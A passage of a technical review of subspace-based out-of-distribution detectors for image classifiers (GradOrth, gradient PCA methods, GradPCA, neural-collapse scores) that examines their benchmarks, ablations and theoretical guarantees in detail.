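The paper's main table gives GradOrth's average as 18.57%, but the four values average 18.88%, which is the figure in one of its appendix tables. GradOrth therefore leads ASH-B by 3.9 percentage points instead of 4.2. Most of that lead comes from Textures, where features also tend to have long residuals.

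The results on Places are hard to interpret, because 59.5% of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked show trained classes. GradOrth flagged about 66% of all Places images, so if that sample is representative, at least 26% of the whole set are images that GradOrth flagged even though they show a trained class. The benchmark counts these mistakes as successes. The same problem affects the ASH-B results.

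On MobileNetV2, a smaller ImageNet network, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 27.7%, compared with 31.6% for the best competitor. The comparison didn't include GradNorm.

Behpour and colleagues tested GradOrth on CIFAR with a DenseNet and six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, they reported an average FPR95 of 12.34% for GradOrth, although the values for the six datasets average 12.01%. ASH-S, a variant of ASH that rescales the remaining entries, averaged 15.1%, and GradNorm averaged 26.8%. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 33.4% for GradOrth, 41.4% for ASH-S and 46.0% for GradNorm.

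Most of GradOrth's lead over ASH-S on CIFAR-100 comes from one OOD set, Places, where GradOrth had an FPR95 of 48.6% and ASH-S had 85.9%. Without Places, the lead shrinks from 8.1 to 2.2 percentage points. GradNorm also did much better than ASH-S on Places, at 57.1%, so the projection cannot explain the whole advantage there. Part of it probably comes from the product of confidence and feature length, which GradOrth and GradNorm both use.

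These results date from 2023. In later tests by Seleznova and colleagues, GradOrth's performance varied across other networks, with an average FPR95 of 35.0% on one ImageNet network and 95.9% on another.

### Similar classes and new styles

Behpour and colleagues also tested near-OOD detection by using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as OOD data for each other. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, GradOrth's AUROC was 90.3% on a ResNet and 94.1% on a DenseNet, compared with 86.4% and 89.3% for softmax probability. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, GradOrth was only slightly better than softmax. It accepted 80.4% of the OOD images on the ResNet and 78.6% on the DenseNet, while softmax accepted about 81% on both.

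Behpour and colleagues also tested new classes and new styles separately. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, which also contains sketches, infographics and quick drawings of the same classes. The table shows AUROC in per cent for distinguishing photographs of the 173 training classes from four other groups.

| Other images | Softmax probability | GradOrth |
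|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 79.3 |
| Sketches of trained classes | 75.5 | 86.2 |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8 | 88.4 |
| Quick drawings of trained classes | 78.8 | 96.5 |

GradOrth separates familiar photographs from sketches of trained classes better than from photographs of new classes. Its advantage over softmax is also larger for new styles than for new classes. This would help a system that should reject every unusual picture, but a system that should recognise a dog in any style would flag many sketches that it might have classified correctly.

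### What "without SVD" could mean

The most important ablation asks whether the subspace helps. Behpour and colleagues removed SVD from the method and reported a higher average FPR95 in every case:

| ID set and network | Without SVD | GradOrth |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.7 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 38.6 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 41.4 | 33.4 |

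GradOrth describes the variant as projecting onto "the space (as opposed to the subspace)" of the network, which can naturally be read as keeping the whole span of the sampled features. For ImageNet, the projection would then probably change nothing, because 10,000 features with 2,048 entries each generally span all 2,048 dimensions. P would be the identity matrix, and the score would be ‖e‖‖h‖, the L2 norm of the full gradient. For CIFAR-10, the 50 sampled features span at most 50 dimensions, so the variant would still discard many directions.

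Under this reading, the ImageNet result conflicts with earlier evidence about norms. Huang and colleagues found that replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raised GradNorm's average FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.8%. In the ImageNet result, the L2 version without projection would have an FPR95 of 32.7%, well below the usual L1 version's 40.3%. Huang and colleagues used a different ResNet, which may explain the reversal, but the difference is large.

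Another reading is that the variant uses the raw feature matrix R in place of U. The formula GUUᵀ would then become GRRᵀ, which isn't a projection. It multiplies the feature's coordinate along each direction by the squared singular value, so a few strong directions dominate the score. Because the features are uncentred, the strongest direction would probably be close to the mean feature. Under this reading, the ablation would compare two ways of weighting directions, and the improvement would not measure the benefit of projecting a gradient.

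The ablation of the retained-variance threshold adds to the uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 33.5% at a threshold of 80% and 33.4% at both 90% and 97%. If "without SVD" means keeping everything, then extending the subspace from 80% to 97% of the squared length makes almost no difference, but adding the last 3% raises FPR95 by eight percentage points. This could happen if unfamiliar features have much of their length in the weakest directions. The mean may also account for so much of the squared length that even the 80% subspace contains the directions that matter. Testing thresholds between 97% and 100% would help distinguish these explanations.

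A more direct test would evaluate the projected feature norm and the error vector's length separately, as Huang and colleagues did for the two factors of GradNorm. Behpour and colleagues' ablations always use the product of the two, so they don't show how well the projected feature norm would work alone, or whether it would combine better with another output score, such as energy.

### Layers, samples and norms

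Behpour and colleagues also applied GradOrth to every layer and averaged the projected norms. In convolutional layers, they treated each small patch of the layer's input as an input vector, so the gradient's directions lie in the span of the patches. Using all layers made the average FPR95 worse by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points in all four settings.

Earlier layers may still contain additional information. A plain average gives more influence to layers with large gradients, whether or not those layers distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones well. The layers also share much of their information about confidence, because backpropagation computes every earlier gradient from the same error vector. If the network predicts a uniform distribution, that vector is zero and so is the gradient in every layer.

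The number of sampled images hardly affects GradOrth's detection performance. Increasing it from 5 to 40 per class changed the average FPR95 from 12.0% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.4% to 32.9% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average was 18.9% with 10, 20 or 30 images per class. This weakens another objection by Seleznova and colleagues, that GradOrth needs large batches and therefore scales poorly to many classes. A detector can also add up the matrices hhᵀ one image at a time and find the same directions from their sum. For ResNet-50, this sum is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix regardless of the number of images.

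Behpour and colleagues compared the L2 norm with the L1, L3, L4 and L∞ norms and with p = 0.3. L2 performed best on all four OOD sets, and L∞, which keeps only the largest absolute entry, performed worst. They argue that L2 suits GradOrth because GradOrth measures the length of a projection, whereas GradNorm measures the overall size of a gradient.

The factorisation gives another reason to treat L2 differently. For any p, the norm still splits into one factor for e and one for Ph, but L2 is the only norm for which the second factor depends solely on the length of Ph. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7. With any norm other than L2, two projected features of equal length can get different scores just because one spreads its length over more entries.

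## How can the subspace be found among the gradients themselves?

GradOrth takes its subspace from features. A more direct approach is to run PCA on the gradients of the training data, ideally over all the network's parameters. This is difficult because PCA needs the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per parameter. A ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, so the matrix has about 125 trillion entries and would take up 500 terabytes. Even storing one gradient for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 2.2 terabytes.

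### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalues

The same directions can come from a matrix whose size depends on the number of images. Let F hold the gradients of N images as its columns, after subtracting their mean. The covariance matrix is proportional to FFᵀ. The product in the other order, FᵀF, has only N rows and N columns, and each entry is the inner product of two images' gradients. If v is an eigenvector of FᵀF with eigenvalue σ, then

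FFᵀ(Fv) = F(FᵀFv) = σ · Fv

so Fv is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is σ, and dividing it by √σ gives a direction of length one.

For example, the gradients (3, 0, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0, −1), left uncentred, give an FᵀF with 10 on its diagonal and 8 elsewhere. Its larger eigenvalue is 18, with eigenvector v = (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying F by v and dividing by √18 gives the main direction of the two gradients, (1, 0, 0, 0), without forming the four-by-four matrix FFᵀ.

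The matrix of inner products between gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is small enough to decompose for a few thousand images, but for all of ImageNet it would be as large as the table that exact kernel PCA needs, and computing Fv would still require every gradient. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids storing the gradients by using random matrices to compress a related matrix, the Fisher matrix. Because the compression is linear, the method can build the compressed matrix in one pass over the data and then estimate the leading eigenvectors from it. Two later methods use the class labels instead.

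### Why gradients from one class look alike

The inner product of two gradients measures how much learning about one input affects the output for another. If a small step in the direction ∇f(x) raises the output f(x), it changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩. In a well-trained classifier, an update for one picture of a dog mostly affects other pictures of dogs. Gradients from the same class therefore have large inner products, and gradients from different classes have small ones. If the images are sorted by class, the matrix of these inner products, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), has blocks of large values along its diagonal. Researchers call the development of this pattern during training NTK alignment. Seleznova and colleagues show the blocks in three small networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

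If alignment were perfect, every gradient would equal the mean gradient of its class. The gradients of C classes would then span at most C dimensions, and the class means would be enough to find that subspace.

Real gradients are only partly aligned with the mean gradient of their class. Wu and colleagues found that the cosine between a test image's gradient and its class mean averaged 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on ImageNet. Two random vectors with millions of entries would have a cosine close to zero, so this alignment is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.47 means that the direction of the class mean accounts for only about 22% of the gradient's squared length.

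### Shortening the gradient

Wu and colleagues replace each gradient with its coordinates along a limited number of directions and pass those coordinates to an existing detector. The method has four steps.

1. **Compute a gradient without a label.** The method differentiates the negative of the energy score, which gives −Σ_k p_k ∇f_k. This is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For a confident prediction, it is nearly the gradient of the winning logit alone, apart from the sign.
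2. **Normalise it.** The method subtracts the mean training gradient and divides each entry by its typical size on the training data. Otherwise the parameters with the largest gradients would dominate. On two CIFAR-10 networks, many of the variance values came out infinite, so Wu and colleagues left out the division.
3. **Choose the directions.** They are either the leading principal components or the average gradients of the classes.
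4. **Take the coordinates.** The inner products with these directions form a vector of 200 numbers for most of the CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for ImageNet.

Power iteration finds the principal components without forming the covariance matrix. It starts from random vectors, then repeatedly multiplies them by the matrix and makes them perpendicular to each other. Each multiplication scales a vector's component along a principal direction by that direction's eigenvalue, so the directions with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate. The matrix need not be formed because it is a product of the gradient table and its transpose, and automatic differentiation can multiply by each in turn while passing through the training data.

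Finding 200 components for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics cards, while averaging each class's gradients took about 22 seconds. Wu and colleagues therefore used class averages for ImageNet and for their largest CIFAR-10 network.

Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores can use the short vectors directly. Softmax and energy scores need logits, so Wu and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on the short vectors of 50,000 ImageNet images. For ResNet-50, this classifier was 74.2% accurate, close to the original network's 76.1%. They also tested ReAct and BATS, a similar method that limits both unusually high and unusually low values, applying the limits only to the last 50 coordinates in both cases.

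All six detectors use only the gradient's position inside the subspace, not the residual on which the reconstruction error and ViM are based.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives average FPR95 in per cent on ResNet-50. The last two columns leave out Places.

| Detector | Features, all four sets | Gradients, all four sets | Features, without Places | Gradients, without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
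| Softmax probability | 64.8 | 32.4 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 27.9 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| ReAct | 30.7 | 23.0 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| BATS | 57.6 | 23.4 | 54.9 | 31.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.3 | 43.4 | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.5 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

Gradients improved five of the six detectors, but much of the improvement comes from Places, where softmax, energy, ReAct and BATS all had an FPR95 of 0.00%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a large difference between ImageNet and Places in gradient space. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ImageNet objects in Places, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. A detector that rejects every Places image may be detecting something other than the content, such as a difference in how the files were prepared. Without Places, the best gradient detector is slightly worse than the best feature detector.

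The results on the other three networks, MobileNetV2, DenseNet and a vision transformer, give more credible support. Their FPR95 on Places with gradients was between 35% and 79%, depending on the detector. On each network, the best gradient detector's average FPR95 was 5.4 to 7.0 percentage points lower than the best feature detector's.

The large gain for BATS is misleading. When BATS is applied to features, its results are almost the same as the plain energy score's on ResNet-50 and identical on MobileNetV2 and DenseNet. The limits therefore had almost no effect on the features, so the baseline was not a useful test of BATS.

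The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 64.1% to 49.3%, about chance. Wu and colleagues don't explain this and didn't test the combination on other ImageNet networks. One possible cause is the centring in step 2. The normalised gradients average to zero, so the class averages, weighted by class size, also add up to zero. The 1,000 coordinates of any input then obey a fixed linear relation, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Software that inverts it anyway will greatly amplify rounding errors.

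### Are as many directions as classes enough?

Wu and colleagues tested how well a few directions represent the gradients of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the relative error, the length of the residual divided by the length of the gradient. One minus the square of this error is approximately the share of the gradient's squared length that the subspace captures.

| Subspace | Error, training images | Error, test images | Share captured, test images |
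|---|---|---|---|
| 10 class averages | 0.66 | 0.68 | 54% |
| 10 principal components | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 200 principal components | 0.08 | 0.08 | 99% |

An error of 0.60 means that ten directions capture 64% of the gradient's squared length on training images, which is a lot for ten directions out of 11.2 million. With perfect alignment, they would capture all of it. The next 190 directions hold another 35%, so on this network the class structure accounts for most of the gradient but leaves out a substantial part.

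The components beyond the first ten also help detection. The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 21.6% with 200 gradient components, 36.1% with ten, and 39.1% with ten class averages. The same score on ordinary features had 27.6%, so gradients did worse than features when reduced to as many directions as there were classes.

According to the study's appendix, 200 components account for about 90% of the variance, which would mean an error of about 0.32 for a typical gradient, rather than 0.08. The 90% and 0.08 figures can both be right if a few very long gradients fit badly. Those gradients would contribute heavily to the total variance but count only once each in the average error.

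Unfamiliar gradients fit the 200-dimensional subspace much worse. The average error for SVHN images was 0.87, which corresponds to a projection ratio of about 0.49, while the ratio for CIFAR-10 test images was nearly 1. The reconstruction error could itself serve as a score, but Wu and colleagues thought it required too much computation for gradients. However, the method already computes the gradient and its coordinates, and these give the residual's length by Pythagoras's theorem if the directions are perpendicular and have length one.

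Judging by the same numbers, ten directions may be enough for a score based on fit, since a detector doesn't need to reconstruct familiar gradients perfectly if unfamiliar ones consistently fit worse. With ten directions, the average error is 0.62 for CIFAR-10 test images and must be at least 0.87 for SVHN, because removing directions can't reduce the error.

### GradPCA

GradPCA (Seleznova et al., ICLR 2026) scores inputs by the projection ratio of their gradients. It needs a function f that computes a single number from the logits, and then works in six steps.

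1. **Average by class.** Compute the mean gradient of f for each of the C classes, g¹ to gᶜ, and the overall mean ḡ.
2. **Centre.** Subtract ḡ from each class mean, and make the results the columns of a matrix G.
3. **Solve the small problem.** Find the eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Σ of GᵀG, which has only C rows and C columns.
4. **Choose k.** Keep the fewest eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to 99% of the total.
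5. **Return to parameter space.** Compute U = GV_kΣ_k^(−1/2), where V_k and Σ_k contain the kept eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This is the step from v to Fv/√σ for all k directions at once.
6. **Score a new input.** Subtract ḡ from its gradient and take the projection ratio:

s(x) = ‖Uᵀ(∇f(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖∇f(x) − ḡ‖

A low ratio suggests an OOD input.

Suppose a network has four parameters and three classes with mean gradients (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). Their mean is (1, 1, 1, 0). After centring, GᵀG has 6 on its diagonal and −3 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 9, 9 and 0. The two nonzero eigenvalues give two directions, the most possible for three classes, because C centred class means span at most C − 1 dimensions. The score is the length of a centred gradient's projection onto these directions, divided by the gradient's full length. A familiar input with the gradient (4,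 0, 1, 0) becomes (3, −1, 0, 0) after centring and has a ratio of 0.93. An unfamiliar one with the gradient (2, 1, 0, 3) becomes (1, 0, −1, 3) and has a ratio of 0.43.

The subspace contains only the directions in which classes differ. If two images of dogs produce different gradients, most of that difference counts as residual, as it would for an unfamiliar input. A variant called GradPCA-Batch includes differences within a class by decomposing the NTK of up to 5,000 individual images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 from 20.2% to 3.0% for BiT-M, a ResNet pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned. For a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose slightly, from 36.8% to 38.1%. Class means were therefore an adequate substitute for the full set of gradients on the ResNet-34, but not on BiT-M.

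Seleznova and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues treat class averages as principal directions, although the averages are generally neither perpendicular to one another nor aligned with the leading eigenvectors. The objection is algebraically correct but matters less than it seems, because the class averages span the same subspace as GradPCA's directions when GradPCA uses the same centred gradients and keeps all its directions. The linear classifier that Wu and colleagues train can also compensate for skewed coordinates. The objection applies to nearest-neighbour distances, which change with the coordinates, but not to the version that uses power iteration. GradPCA also takes the residual into account, which is the more important difference.

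### Average or maximum logit?

The GradPCA paper defines the default output f as the largest logit when describing the method, but as the average of the logits when describing the experiments. According to the appendix, the implementation can only sum the gradients of all logits or score each logit separately, and the main benchmarks use the sum. This sum is C times the gradient of the average logit, where C is the number of logits. The factor C cancels in the projection ratio, so the main benchmark scores match those for the average logit.

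The number of directions that GradPCA keeps on ImageNet is also evidence for the average. By default, the method uses only the parameters of the last layer. In that layer, the gradient of the largest logit is nonzero only in the row of the predicted class, so the mean gradients of different classes would be nearly perpendicular. If they also had similar lengths, a 99% threshold would keep almost all of the 999 possible directions. But GradPCA kept 568 on one network and 432 on another.

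This choice has a consequence that Seleznova and colleagues don't mention. The average logit's gradient with respect to the last-layer weights is a table in which every row is h/C. It consists of C identical copies of the feature, scaled down, and contains nothing about the prediction. The copies and the scale cancel in the ratio, which leaves

s(x) = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

where μ is the mean feature and P projects onto the span of the centred class-mean features. The gradient with respect to the offset b is the same for every input, so centring removes it. As described, default GradPCA is therefore a feature score. It resembles the ratio that Ben Ammar and colleagues used, but with a subspace computed from class means.

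This also weakens the objection to GradOrth's use of feature directions for gradients. In a single linear layer, the gradient's outer-product form links it to the features, and default GradPCA relies on the same link. The objection is stronger for a whole network, where feature directions alone don't determine the gradients of earlier layers.

The GradPCA-Vec results don't fit this description. GradPCA-Vec scores each logit separately, and it had an FPR95 of 9.8% on the CIFAR-10 BiT-M network, compared with 20.2% for the default. In the last layer, the gradient of a single logit is one copy of h, so each score should equal the default. GradPCA-Vec probably also used other layers, which Seleznova and colleagues call feasible for datasets with few classes.

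### Gradients from earlier layers

In earlier layers, GradPCA uses information that the final feature lacks. The table shows average FPR95 in per cent on CIFAR-10 for the four blocks of a ResNet, with block 4 closest to the output.

| Parameters | BiT-M | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer (default) | 20.2 | 36.8 |
| Block 4 | 10.4 | 55.7 |
| Block 3 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| Block 2 | 47.7 | 95.4 |
| Block 1 | not reported | 96.7 |

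The best block roughly halves the error on both networks, but it differs between them, and the wrong block can make detection much worse. The choice is even less predictable on CIFAR-100, where Seleznova and colleagues tested smaller units within each block. On BiT-M, the third unit of block 3 had an FPR95 of 15.3%, compared with 27.9% for the default, but the units on either side had 36.6% and 61.6%. Seleznova and colleagues recommend choosing the layer by experiment. Their comparison uses the OOD test sets, so its best results show what is possible when the unfamiliar inputs are known in advance.

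They attribute the poor results in early layers to weak NTK alignment. But their pictures of alignment show the sum of the separate logits' kernels, whereas the method uses the kernel of the average logit. These two kernels can differ considerably outside the last layer.

The average logit is also an unusual quantity to differentiate. It equals w̄ᵀh plus a constant, where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The entries of the cross-entropy error vector add up to zero, so a training step on this loss changes the individual rows of W but not their average. Only weight decay, which shrinks all weights, changes w̄. The gradient in an earlier layer therefore describes how the parameters move the feature along w̄, a direction that the classification loss did not train. The results show that this can still work, but NTK alignment of the separate logits doesn't explain why.

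### Cost and sensitivity

Computing the class means takes about as long as one pass of training. On one graphics card, it took Seleznova and colleagues an hour and a half for ImageNet, ten minutes for CIFAR-100 and two minutes for CIFAR-10. Using a tenth of the ImageNet training images gave nearly the same FPR95 as using all of them (35.6% and 36.6%, respectively).

At test time, GradPCA processed about 2,000 to 2,650 images per second on the CIFAR networks. On ImageNet it processed 103 to 128 per second, compared with about 460 to 475 for softmax probability and 88 to 89 for nearest neighbours. Wu and colleagues' method took 748 milliseconds per image with ResNet-50 on older hardware, and the backward pass took nearly all of that time.

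Storing GradPCA's directions takes up to 7.5 GB for ImageNet and 78 MB for CIFAR-100. The paper gives 7.8 MB for CIFAR-10, but the same calculation yields 0.8 MB. In the default version, most of this memory holds repeated copies of features. Storing 1,000 directions in feature space instead would take about 8 MB for ImageNet, and the detector would not have to compute gradients.

Lowering the retained-variance threshold also saves memory. The next table shows its effect on two ImageNet networks, BiT-M and BiT-S (which was trained on ImageNet alone).

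| Threshold | Directions, BiT-M | FPR95, BiT-M (%) | Directions, BiT-S | FPR95, BiT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 568 | 66.2 | 432 | 36.6 |
| 97% | 400 | 62.0 | 274 | 40.2 |
| 95% | 322 | 61.9 | 208 | 41.4 |
| 90% | 221 | 63.6 | 132 | 46.5 |

Changing the threshold moved AUROC by less than three percentage points but raised FPR95 on BiT-S by ten. Seleznova and colleagues describe the method as largely stable under reasonable changes to the threshold, which is fair for AUROC but not for FPR95 on BiT-S. The best threshold differs between the two networks, and no rule predicts it. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly matters, because any threshold above 90% usually keeps all nine directions.

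The random seed used in training has a similar effect. Across ten VGG16 networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10, GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 86.2% to 89.8% and its FPR95 from 53.9% to 64.3%. With SVHN as the OOD set, FPR95 ranged from 37.1% to 64.9%. A difference of a few points between two detectors on a single trained network could therefore disappear or reverse after retraining with another seed.

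GradPCA also depends on how well the network has learned its classes. Seleznova and colleagues trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing some of the labels. With correct labels, test accuracy was 88% and GradPCA's AUROC was 86.5%. With half the labels changed, these fell to 41% and 60.4%, and with 80% changed, to 12% and 49.6%. The drop in AUROC is consistent with the NTK alignment explanation, but features also become less informative when a network learns from wrong labels. The experiment included no other detector, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

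## Which unfamiliar inputs can a subspace score catch, and which must it miss?

If the vectors of all familiar inputs lie in a subspace, an input whose vector lies outside it must be unfamiliar. Seleznova and colleagues built theorems on this observation that apply to any vector z a network computes from an input, such as a feature or a gradient. In these theorems, an input is OOD if it lies outside the region where familiar inputs occur, whatever its label.

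### A certificate for a single input

Let S be the average of zzᵀ over all familiar inputs, including those outside the training set. Familiar vectors lie in the range of S, the space spanned by its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. Let P project onto that space. The first theorem guarantees that an input is OOD if z has a nonzero residual, that is, if ‖Pz‖ < ‖z‖.

To prove this, let v be the residual z − Pz. The average squared component of familiar vectors along v is zero. The input's own vector z has a positive component along v, and if z changes continuously with the input, the vectors of all sufficiently similar inputs also have a positive component along v. If familiar inputs could occur among those similar ones, they would raise the average above zero. So none occur there, and the input is OOD.

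For example, if the third coordinate of every familiar feature is zero, an input with the feature (4, 3, 0.01) is certainly OOD. The theorem's only assumption about how inputs are distributed is that familiar vectors have a finite average squared length. The continuity condition holds for the features of a ReLU network. Gradients can jump where a ReLU unit switches on or off, so the theorem doesn't cover inputs exactly on those boundaries.

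A residual proves that an input is OOD, but an input without one may still be OOD.

### The certificate with estimated directions

A detector has to estimate S from a sample, and the estimate will be slightly tilted relative to S, so even a familiar input can have a small residual. The second theorem allows for this by requiring a larger residual.

The theorem assumes that S has exactly C nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ_C, and that the estimate differs from S by at most ε in any direction. The detector projects onto the C leading directions of the estimate. An input is then certainly OOD if

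‖Pz‖² / ‖z‖² < 1 − 2ε / (λ_C − ε)

The bound comes from the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a subspace can tilt when its matrix changes slightly. With λ_C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. GradPCA's score is the unsquared ratio, so the score would have to be below 0.88.

The requirement tightens quickly as the error grows. The squared ratio must be below 0.50 for ε = 0.2 and below 0.14 for ε = 0.3. The right-hand side reaches zero at ε = λ_C/3. Since a squared ratio can't be negative, the theorem gives no guarantee for errors of that size or larger.

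Keeping ε below λ_C/3 may take a lot of data. Seleznova and colleagues bound the sampling error for N images by an unspecified constant times R²√(log(N/δ)/N), where R is the greatest possible length of z and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Since the C eigenvalues add up to the average squared length, λ_C is at most R²/C. If the constant were 1 and δ were 5%, the bound would require at least 11,000 images for ten classes and about 200 million for a thousand, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. The true error may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but a certificate requires knowing the true error.

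A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't quite describe GradPCA. It assumes that the true matrix has low rank and that the estimate is noisy. GradPCA instead uses class means to build a low-rank estimate of a true matrix that, as Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge, may have full rank. If the true matrix does have full rank, the theorem's main assumption fails.

### When familiar vectors fill the space

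By the third theorem, a certificate is possible only if familiar vectors span fewer dimensions than the vectors of all possible inputs. Otherwise P changes no vector, every ratio is 1, and the detector flags no input. This is why subspace scores don't use logits. Training pushes the logits of each class in a different direction, so the logits of familiar inputs generally span all C dimensions.

A subspace score can catch an unfamiliar input only if the input's vector has a component in a direction that the training data doesn't use. Seleznova and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with a map that sends every familiar input to a fixed vector v and every other input to zero. As printed, the example fails because the zero vector lies in every subspace and has no residual. It works if the map instead sends unfamiliar inputs to a second vector that is not a multiple of v.

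Real covariance matrices are rarely exactly low-rank. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured the features of ResNet-50 networks trained on eight specialised image collections. In six of them, the 64 leading directions out of 2,048 held more than 88% of the variance. A detector that discards the weaker directions can still catch unfamiliar inputs, but a large residual is only evidence, not proof, that an input is OOD, because the training features also vary somewhat in those directions.

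Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any detector and any familiar data, there is some kind of OOD data on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, and half of all inputs are OOD. If it accepts every OOD input, it is wrong on 52.5% of all inputs. A subspace score can therefore be useful only if the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice tend to lie outside the subspace.

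### Why features might lie near a small subspace

The main reason to expect low-rank features is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four properties:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
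2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes.
3. Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as its centred class mean.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the centred class means lie in a plane and point 120 degrees apart. With C classes, they span C − 1 dimensions. In a fully collapsed ten-class network with 512 feature entries, the centred training features would therefore have no component in 503 directions, and any component of a new input in those directions would show that it is OOD.

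Complete collapse is a limit that practical networks only approach. Liu and Qin built a detector that needs only the trend. It subtracts the mean training feature μ and measures how closely the result points along the weight vector w_c of the predicted class:

pScore = w_cᵀ(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

This score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and w_c, multiplied by the length of w_c. A low value suggests an OOD input. Because the score compares the feature with a single class direction, it can detect inputs that lie inside the subspace but between classes. In the three-class example, a feature halfway between two weight vectors has a projection ratio of 1, but its cosine with either vector is only 0.5.

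The full detector, NCI, adds a small multiple of the feature's L1 norm, because features of familiar inputs tend to lie farther from the origin. Liu and Qin select the multiplier using images of random noise. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for only 50 epochs, NCI separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for softmax probability.

Liu and Qin point out that pScore is weaker when familiar features form looser clusters, as they do in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It can also fail on smaller datasets. Seleznova and colleagues tested pScore (NCI without the norm) on a pretrained BiT-M network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Its average FPR95 was 69.7%, about the same as softmax probability (69.0%) and far worse than GradPCA (27.9%).

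### Unfamiliar features can collapse too

All four properties concern familiar data, so detectors based on collapse have to assume that unfamiliar features fall outside the class subspace, or train the network to make them do so. NECO, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, relies on the observation that OOD features are nearly perpendicular to the familiar subspace.

*ProSub* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2024) instead trains for this separation. It learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, some of which belong to unknown classes. It scores each image by the cosine of the angle between its feature and the span of the class means. It also estimates which unlabelled images are OOD, and an extra loss term lowers their cosines while raising those of the rest.

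Without such a term, training can remove the directions that a detector needs. Yang and colleagues studied classifiers trained on images from a single visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Information about the domain doesn't help tell the classes apart, so minimizing the classification loss doesn't require the network to keep it. A holiday photograph may then produce a feature with almost no component outside the class subspace.

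The effective rank measures the compression, and equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. In six of the eight collections, this rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks (62 times) and rubbish (13 times), which vary much more within each class.

Yang and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour, softmax and energy scores can barely distinguish familiar from unfamiliar features when both groups have almost no length outside the class subspace and occupy similar positions inside it. They give a similar argument for Mahalanobis scores, which usually cap the weight on directions of very low variance.

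Their measurements show that the compression was incomplete. On average, unfamiliar inputs still had more squared length outside the subspace than familiar ones, in 28 of 30 data splits for six collections and in all ten splits for the other two. A residual score would therefore retain some signal, but the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap heavily even when their averages differ. Yang and colleagues report that standard detectors can have an FPR95 above 50% even under extreme changes of domain.

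Their remedy is to train the classifier to reproduce some of the information that it doesn't need to predict class labels. This information comes from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on varied images. The added training lowered ViM's average FPR95 on inputs from other domains by 10.8 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether tighter clusters generally help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that compact, well-separated classes help because they overlap less with OOD features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse when a loss term forced features towards their class centres. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) blames this compression for detectors' failure on images with simple geometric structure. These positions are compatible if compressing familiar features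 makes residuals more informative only when unfamiliar features are not compressed too, because compressing both removes the contrast between them.

### Changes along familiar directions

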